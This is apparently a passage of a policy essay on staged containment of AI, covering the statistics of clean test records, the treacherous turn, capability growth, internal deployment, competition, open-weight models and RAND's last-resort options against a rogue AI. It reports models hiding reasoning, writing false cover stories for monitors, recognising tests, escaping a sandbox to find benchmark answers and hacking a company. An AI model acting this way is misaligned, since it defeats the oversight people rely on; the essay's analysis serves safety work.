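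OpenAI was already cautious because its unreleased models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. Astra was not involved. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the hack and the Astra results as signs of growing risk.

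OpenAI released Astra in September, less than eight weeks after the warning. That was too little time to build a long record of good behaviour, so the decision to widen access presumably rested more on the new safeguards than on trust in the model. A critic could say OpenAI should have waited, but the decision is also consistent with a reasonable reading of the framework, which requires safeguards to match the danger and does not require a model to earn access.

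### What a clean record proves

Suppose the laboratory wants its model to earn access, and the model moves the arm 10,000 times without an unsafe movement. The laboratory can use statistics to put an upper limit on how often the model might still move the arm unsafely.

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

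(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. This rule of thumb applied to the drug trial with 3,000 patients.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million later uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | About 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
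| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | About 3 |

10,000 trials without a failure are compatible with up to 300 failures in a million later uses. This is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. A single failure in the 10,000 trials would raise the bound to about 470 in a million.

Whether 300 failures are acceptable depends on the channel. The laboratory could tolerate 300 spills of dyed water but not 300 attempts to break into a hospital's computers, and even one failure would be too many for a nuclear command system. To show with the same confidence that a million uses would cause no more than one failure on average, the laboratory would need about three million trials without a failure. For rare and catastrophic failures, a clean record can never be long enough on its own, which is a good reason to keep some channels closed at every stage.

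The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the laboratory ran 50 different tasks 200 times each, it would have 10,000 trials, but the repeats of a task might all succeed or fail for the same reason. In the worst case, the 10,000 trials count as only 50, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to 5.8%.

Even a perfect trial record covers only the model that was tested and the channels it had. If the laboratory replaces that model with a more capable version, the record does not cover the new one. The new version may make fewer mistakes but also be able to do harm that the old one could not have done even if it had tried.

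A new channel makes failures possible that could not have happened in earlier trials. A model that never spilled water has shown nothing about how it handles flammable solvent fumes. Similarly, a model without a browser can't send a false tip to the police, so its clean record in the sandbox is not evidence about whether it would send one if it could. The 3/*n* rule therefore supports letting a model continue as before much better than it supports widening its access, which is what the managers have to decide.

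They can reduce this problem by changing one thing at a time. The model might get one new solvent in tiny quantities, for a few supervised trials a day, with the same arm and software. Each step would still go beyond the evidence, but by less. This is slow, and a laboratory that replaces its model every few months may not finish the steps for one model before the next arrives.

The failure rate can also change when the model is under pressure or thinks someone is testing it. GPT-5.2 looked unusually peaceful in the King's College nuclear games until the games had deadlines. Testers can add deadlines, but it is much harder to test how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

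### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that an AI's good behaviour in confinement may be worthless as evidence of its aims. Suppose an AI's aims conflict with those of its makers. While it is weak, it depends on them, and they will change it or shut it down if it misbehaves. If it understands this, it will cooperate, because good behaviour is the best way to get out. An AI with good aims will also cooperate, so the makers see the same record in both cases. The AI with conflicting aims changes its behaviour only once it is too strong for anyone to stop. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

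He thought that past experience would make the mistake more tempting. Weak systems usually become safer as they become more intelligent, just as a better self-driving car crashes less often. After years of such progress, people who warned about the next model would already have raised many false alarms. An AI might also hide how capable it was so that its makers would not realise it had become dangerous.

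How much the argument weakens the evidence from a clean record depends on how often a deceptive AI would slip up in testing. Suppose the managers think there is a 10% chance that their model is hiding bad aims, and that a model with good aims would always pass their tests. The table shows what they should believe after 10,000 clean trials, using Bayes' rule for updating probabilities.

| How often a deceptive model slips | Chance that the model is deceptive, after 10,000 clean trials |
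|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 trials | About 1 in 200,000 |
| Once in 100,000 trials | About 9% |
| Never | 10%, as before |

With a clumsy deceiver, testing works extremely well. With a perfect one, it achieves nothing, and more tests do not help.

The philosopher John Danaher objected in 2015 that the treacherous turn argument proves too much. If an AI with hidden bad aims could display any kind of good behaviour, no observation of its behaviour could show that it was safe. He compared this with the view that people can infer nothing about God from apparently pointless suffering, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Anyone who accepts such an argument has to give up far more ordinary reasoning than they intended.

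This is a fair warning against explaining everything as deception. The danger remains, though, because an AI that has read about its own tests is better able to deceive people than a bridge or a drug is. Researchers can look for evidence that is harder to fake than a model's answers, such as patterns in its internal activity, but these methods are not yet reliable enough to settle the question.

A more practical reply is that weak models would reveal bad aims before strong ones could hide them. *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely* expects several years in which AIs are capable enough to study but too weak to break out of their containers. It compares the first of them to the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor, rather than to the first atomic bomb test. During this period, researchers could set up honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and catch models that took them. A treacherous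 turn could succeed only if an AI acquired bad aims, understood its situation and learned to lie very well without first going through a stage of lying badly.

Recent events partly support the reply. Models have cheated on tests, worked around restrictions on websites and attacked real companies, and people caught them, often because the models made little effort to hide it. But catching a model that lies badly helps only if developers remove the cause of the lying. If they train the model until the visible signs disappear, it may have better aims or may just hide its aims better, and the test results would look the same either way.

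Models have also become good at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive AI, trained models not to break rules secretly. The models then did so much less often, but they also remarked more often that they might be in a test. Those remarks made good behaviour more likely, so some of the improvement may have come from the models suspecting they were being tested.

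The problem seems to have grown in 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a false "cover story" for the people who monitor it. Her sources are unnamed insiders, and she gives no figures for how often this happens. Anthropic's August risk report lists limitations of its analysis, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

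A model that recognises a test does not necessarily have bad aims, since many tests are unrealistic and it may only have read the test carefully. But the trials are then not a fair sample of the model's later behaviour, and the 3/*n* rule requires a fair sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this weakness of fixed tests and describes other methods, including simulated deployment, monitoring of real internal use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use is probably the most informative of these because the model faces real opportunities, but it reveals some failures only after they have happened.

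### How fast abilities grow

The reply to Bostrom works only if the AI is clumsy at deception for long enough that people can notice and respond. This depends on premise 1 of the argument for staged containment, that abilities grow gradually.

METR has produced the best-known measurement of the pace of AI progress. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 an updated analysis put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, a little over four months. In February 2026 METR estimated a length of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range from 6 to 98 hours. The range was wide because METR was running out of hard enough tasks.

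If the length of task a model can complete doubles every 131 days, it grows by about 8% in two weeks and 25% in six weeks, and is about seven times as long after a year. Growth has been gradual in the sense that anyone who followed the trend should not have been surprised when models began to finish a day's work on their own. But a laboratory that reviews its model's access once a year would have a very different model by the next review, unless it kept the old version.

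A particular ability can also appear suddenly even when the overall trend is steady. Many dangerous tasks consist of a long series of steps that must all succeed, so an ordinary improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model cannot retry any of them. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the attack in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 19%, and at 99% it completes 72%.

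The AI Security Institute saw something similar with its 32-step attack on a small company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and sometimes finished. Judged only by finished attacks, the new ability seemed to appear suddenly, but the number of completed steps gave some warning.

Other tests show sharper jumps between successive models. In robot trials where GPT-5.5 succeeded less than 1% of the time, Astra later succeeded 22% of the time. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a High rating for cybersecurity and Astra a possible Critical rating. By December 2026, Astra had also broken into a hardened test network that GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take over. A dangerous ability can therefore appear within a single stage, and sometimes between one model and the next, even while average performance across many tasks rises smoothly.

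Developers can respond by setting the threshold below the point of danger. Anthropic's first policy planned tests each time a model's effective computing power grew fourfold, with a safety margin so that the model would trigger a warning before it became dangerous. The laboratory could do the same by measuring separate steps of an attack instead of whole attacks. But the margin has to be at least as large as the biggest likely jump in capability between two tests, and recent jumps have been large. Anthropic's August report also lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation.

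The evidence supports a weak form of premise 1. People can see the general direction of growth months ahead, which is enough time to build safeguards they will probably need, but they can't rely on foreseeing each particular ability. Managers should therefore test every new model for dangerous abilities before giving it the access its predecessor had, however well the predecessor behaved.

### The stage before release

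Developers usually use a model internally before giving anyone else access. This stage has become longer and more important because the strongest models are now unreleased. According to Mills, Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a research version of Claude, for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates in November 2026. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff and outside researchers have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

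If a company limits a model to internal use, strangers can't ask it for help with a cyberattack, and the company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than it could millions of customers. The company could still share the benefits, for example by using the model to design medicines and selling the results. Holding a model at this stage for a long time is a sensible way to limit misuse.

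Keeping a model internal closes the main channels for misuse, but it does much less about a model that has bad aims of its own. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Inside the developer's offices, the model may have better means of acting on those aims than any customer would give it. It may write the company's code, run experiments on the company's computers and help to train the next model. The people who decide whether to trust it also read its work every day. In its August report, Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour to be less likely in outside use than inside the company.

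Internal use also produces less independent evidence. Customers find failures that employees miss, and journalists and outside researchers can study a public model without anyone's permission. If a model is only used internally, the people who judge its record mostly work for the company that wants to use it. The August report even includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well find mistakes that people miss, but its opinion is weak evidence about whether models like it are hiding something.

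Developers have responded by treating internal use as a separate stage with its own limits. OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools, EconoTimes reports. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic's August report describes a review before a model enters internal use.

In November Anthropic added a 14-day waiting period after training any model that "advances the frontier", before the company uses it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This is a form of staged containment because it temporarily keeps a new model out of research through which it could influence its successors. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, describes the rule as experimental and a small first step.

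Fourteen days is enough for automated tests and a few audits, but it would not catch failures like the false police tip, which took two months to come to light. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants lawmakers to consider a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model helps to develop the next one. That would be closer to the time some failures take to surface.

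Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It delayed pretraining, the first phase of training, by at least six weeks for its next model, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Nolan writes that the company may extend the delay in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to get through this period safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

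These pauses are decisions to hold a stage, and the companies give something up to make them. But Anthropic chose their length and will decide when they end. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed earlier pauses but told Fortune that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A pause without a published threshold has no clear condition for ending, and managers under commercial pressure can easily persuade themselves that it has lasted long enough.

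OpenAI has proposed making the comparison with a threshold earlier, during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI treats that as a goal. A first check at the end of training may come too late, because a model can acquire dangerous abilities during training, and the Astra monitoring shows that OpenAI expects the model might also act on them then.

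A later OpenAI proposal would require every leading developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before taking AI past each of a series of limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, which is a sensible place to start because every other threshold depends on what people can observe. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company has not yet specified where the first limit lies or what a developer must do to pass the check.

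## Keeping the limits in place when others do not

Suppose the laboratory follows its own rule perfectly. Its model has spent eight months controlling a slow robotic arm in a closed cabinet, with no browser, email account or bank card. A rival sells a model of similar ability that has all three. The laboratory's customers begin to leave, and each month its managers find it harder to explain the delay. The evidence about the model's safety hasn't changed, so the pressure to give it more access comes entirely from outside. Shared checks of the kind OpenAI has proposed would relieve that pressure only if the rival took part.

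### What an open channel earns

Waiting is hard even for developers who are not reckless. Suppose, for illustration, that opening a channel early earns one of ten developers 10 units of profit, but the extra risk costs each of the ten, including that developer, 2 units on average. Opening the channel leaves that developer 8 units better off than waiting, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten open it, each gains 10 and loses 20, ending up 10 units worse off than if all had waited. Armed forces face the same problem when they suspect that the enemy's drones now operate without approval.

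The profits are now real. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that browses the web, sends email and books travel. Six weeks later, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. About 25% of them use it on any given day. More than a quarter of users shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* uses a stricter measure, based on internal data from a few weeks after the launch, and finds that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week.

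Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. It already earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps, and it expects Muse to bring in more. A Muse that could only recommend a sofa would earn Meta much less than one that could buy it. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that people spent so much in the first week that Meta had to work with the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits, which presumably existed to control financial risk.

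OpenAI unveiled a rival service, Dots, three weeks after Muse. Three weeks is too short to build such a product, so OpenAI must have seen the opportunity well before Meta's launch. Dots can also browse, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI first offered Dots to subscribers paying $100 a month and extended it to the $20 plan on 2 December. There seems to be no public figure for how many people use it.

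The launch of Dots looks a little like staged containment, because a small group used the agent before a larger one did. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company started small because the agents needed a lot of computing power and it wanted to learn how people would use them. OpenAI also says it made Dots more reliable in the meantime. But it attributed the timing of the wider release mainly to cheaper computing, and on the same day it expanded the agent's access by letting it sign in to websites through a password manager.

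In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that developers won't. They argue that an AI that can read email and use the web makes more money, so companies will keep giving AIs more access until there are too many interactions for people to monitor. They also argue that a company that kept its AI tightly constrained would lose control of the future to a more reckless competitor.

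Muse and Dots support this argument for products, but it is less accurate about what happens before release. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that companies train AIs on internet-connected computers, even though the AIs themselves have no access during training. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted network access during training and testing. These limits slow developers down and inconvenience them but lose them little revenue, because no customer is paying for a model to go online during a test. Where customers do pay for access, developers have mostly allowed it and required approval for the riskiest actions, such as purchases.

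### Ten developers and one bad year

Suppose each of the ten developers has a 95% chance of keeping its limits in place in any given year, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all ten keep them in place for one year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Over five years it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

| Chance that each developer keeps its limits in a given year | All ten keep them for one year | All ten keep them for five years |
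|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 11% | About 1 in 70,000 |

A shared rule with inspections and penalties would help by making each developer more likely to keep the limits. If there were ten developers acting independently, and the rule raised each one's chance of going a year without a lapse from 95% to 99%, the chance that none of them lapsed would rise from about 60% to 90%. Raising that chance to 95% would require each developer to be about 99.5% reliable, which would be hard for a company in a competitive market.

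When developers come under pressure at the same time, lapses occur in fewer years but involve more developers. Suppose that nine years in ten are calm and all ten developers keep their limits. In the tenth year, a war or a rival's breakthrough puts them all under pressure, and each has only a 50% chance of holding out. Each developer is still 95% reliable on average. The chance that all ten keep their limits in a given year is about 90%, because the lapses are concentrated in the bad years. But the chance that at least five give way in the same year is about 6%, compared with about 1 in 16,000 if they decided independently.

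A long calm period is therefore weak evidence that the limits would survive a crisis. Pressure can also spread between developers, because the first to open a channel takes customers from the others. This pressure makes every developer less reliable at keeping the limits and moves them all down the table.

Some lapses might do no harm, such as one developer letting its agent book hotels a few months early. The calculation matters most for channels where a single lapse could be catastrophic, and competitors also have the strongest reasons to agree on those channels. The United States and China have at least stated a common position on nuclear launch decisions, but they have no similar position on AI agents making purchases.

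### Models that anyone can run

So far the calculation includes only the companies that train models. When one of them publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and decide what to connect it to. If 1,000 organisations ran copies, and each had a 99.9% chance of keeping a particular channel closed for a year, the chance that all of them would keep it closed would be about 37%. The developer can't withhold a connection from a copy on somebody else's computer, and usually won't know the connection exists.

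Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months from the research group Epoch AI and calculates a gap of 4.4 months from METR's measurements of task length. The gap in hacking ability may be larger, as the AI Security Institute found in 2025. The leading companies' strongest internal models are also ahead of any that the public can compare.

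These gaps limit how much a closed developer can achieve by waiting. If the laboratory withholds a browser from its model for a year, other people will probably be connecting browsers to comparable open models for about the last eight months of that year. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research is much shorter than the gap, but the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants lawmakers to consider would take up most of it.

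Few people can run the largest open models at home. Kimi K3, the model that K3.1 Pro builds on, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory even when compressed to four bits each. Most users therefore rent access from hosting companies. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), one of these companies, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Governments could require hosts to watch for attacks and close accounts. This would restore some control over ordinary users but do little about a state or criminal group with its own machines.

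A government could also ban the publication of powerful models' weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Open models have advantages, since a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and outside researchers can study its internal workings. A national ban would also leave models from other countries available for download.

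### Moonshot's attempt to limit ability

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still decide what the model learns. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. The company had a recent reason for caution, because in August K3 had escaped from a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

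*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new model would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement apparently came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot could not remove without spoiling the product. An attacker who finds 81% too low can use DeepSeek's model, or train K3.1 Pro further on the missing material.

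The attempt was still worthwhile. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and apparently did little harm to its ordinary programming. On one coding test, it scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. For hacking, removing dangerous material provides a short delay at best. The method may work better in fields such as virology, where much of the relevant knowledge is specialised and hard for a model to work out from general skill.

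### Taking access back

The developer of a closed model has the technical means to go back a stage quickly, because it controls the computers that run every copy. When Anthropic suspended live internet access for its evaluations, the disruption fell on its own researchers. Suspending that access for 10 million Muse users would interrupt unfinished orders, journeys and refunds, and would not recall the messages the agents had already sent.

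Businesses would find it harder still. A company that lets agents handle its invoices may no longer employ the people who used to do it, and its remaining staff may have forgotten how. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots are on by default for Enterprise customers, so a firm can come to rely on them without deciding to. Zuckerberg wants billions of Muse agents working together in a network. The developer of such a widespread service would need overwhelming evidence of danger before it dared to switch it off. Current American policy forbids suppliers of military systems to switch them off at all.

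Managers can prepare for this while the access is still new. They can make each permission expire after a few months unless somebody renews it. They can also regularly have staff work a day without the AI, so that people could take over by hand, as the waterworks staff did at Aliquippa.

None of this helps with copies outside the developer's control. Moonshot can't recall K3.1 Pro, and a company can't recall stolen weights either. The extreme case is an AI that copies itself from one computer to another and resists removal.

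### RAND's study of last resorts

Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's work on robots, examines three kinds of response to such an AI in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens both human well-being on a large scale and the survival of the US government. The responses he considers could have global reach, and the United States might carry them out alone and at short notice.

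| Option | Intended effect on the AI | Damage to everyone else | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse destroys the electronics and power supply it needs | Long power cuts, loss of communications, possibly nuclear war | Buildings shield many computers |
| Shutting down the internet | It can no longer spread or coordinate its copies | Severe disruption to banking, public safety, industry and military operations | The AI may find other routes, and existing copies survive |
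| Releasing other AI programs against it | They take its computing power or delete it | Infected computers, and perhaps a second AI out of control | The programs may lose, or may be as dangerous as their target |

The pulse from a nuclear explosion in space induces high voltages in wires. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, it would put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But one explosion produces a field close to that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses to let the atmosphere recover.

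Even then the computers might survive. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the field to a tenth, and large data centres may be similarly well shielded. The power grid is much more exposed. Its failure would cut off electricity to the AI, but also to the hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks that people would need to keep fighting it. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate.

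Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, and Vermeer examined three ways to do it. One relies on the announcements that large networks constantly exchange about which addresses they can reach. If all the biggest network companies withdrew these announcements, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. Most of those companies are probably outside the United States.

The government would have more influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run its 13 root servers. If the servers went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired. This would disrupt people, who depend on the names, but a capable AI could avoid the problem by keeping a list of the numerical addresses.

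Cutting the physical links would be slower. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 existing and planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, though the rest could take other routes. Whichever method a government chose, people would still have to organise the removal of the AI from each infected machine without using the internet.

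Programs that fight the AI directly would do less damage if they worked. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the hostile AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the hostile AI and delete them. It could have whole data centres to itself, while its opponent would have to steal computing power. But it might need as much independence as the hostile AI to win, and people might then be unable to control it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objects in *Import AI 436* that such tools would probably have to be, or depend on, a superintelligence that is already on humanity's side, in which case people would be in much less danger to begin with.

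Officials would also have to work out what was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was responsible was a central need, because the international response depended on it.

Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan joint responses in advance and concentrate on prevention. He deliberately makes extreme assumptions and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would be far cheaper and might work well against an AI that exists in only a few places. In staged containment, going back a stage gets harder with every copy of the model outside the developer's control. A laboratory should therefore guard its model's weights, and any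 channel through which the model could copy itself, more strictly than channels that only let it do damage in one place.

### Why the limits might hold anyway

People have kept dangerous technologies within limits before. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that required stronger physical barriers for riskier experiments, then relaxed them over several years as the work proved safer than many had feared. This staged containment worked, but it had advantages that efforts to contain AI lack. Commercial pressure was still weak, and the institutes could withhold grants from laboratories that broke the rules.

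Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because governments wanted them badly. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Restraint was imperfect, but far better than a simple calculation treating each state's decision as independent would have suggested, because treaties, inspections, alliances and threats changed what each state stood to gain. Rules for training the largest AI models could use some of the same methods, because training needs many specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. These methods would be harder to apply to the copying of finished models, which requires only a download.

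Liability could change the incentives without an international agreement. In the example with ten developers, the one that opened a channel early gained 10 units and caused 20 units of expected harm, of which it bore only 2. If courts made it pay for all the harm, it would lose 10 units by opening the channel and would do better to wait. Liability works for ordinary damage that a victim can trace to a particular company, but it works badly for catastrophes and open-weight models. A company can't pay more than it owns, and the users of open-weight models may be anonymous or unable to pay.

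RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes an early 2025 survey in which 24 American specialists judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They had limited optimism about most of the measures and became more sceptical as the rounds went on. They answered before the incidents of 2026, which may have made strict rules politically easier.

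Customers are a more immediate source of restraint. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects businesses to adopt agents unevenly and to become keener once it is clear that agents can operate safely. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard for how personal agents deal with a shop's own agents, which Li expects to replace agents that navigate websites as a person would. An agent can do much less through a channel that carries only orders, prices and delivery dates than through a browser, so the profitable design may also be the safer one here. But customers mainly demand limits that protect themselves. A shopper cares whether the agent overspends, and has little reason to ask whether it might break into someone else's server.

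States can also gain by being careful alone. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster and becoming more resilient, whatever course AI takes. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* extends the idea to open-weight models. If defenders could stop an AI at the moment it tried to do harm, it would matter less who ran it or what they had connected it to.

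No country is close to that level of defence, but a waterworks can isolate its pumps without waiting for anyone's agreement. Its operators also get some warning, because open models lag behind closed ones. After a closed model first shows that it can carry out a new kind of attack, they may have three or four months before anyone can download a model that can do the same.
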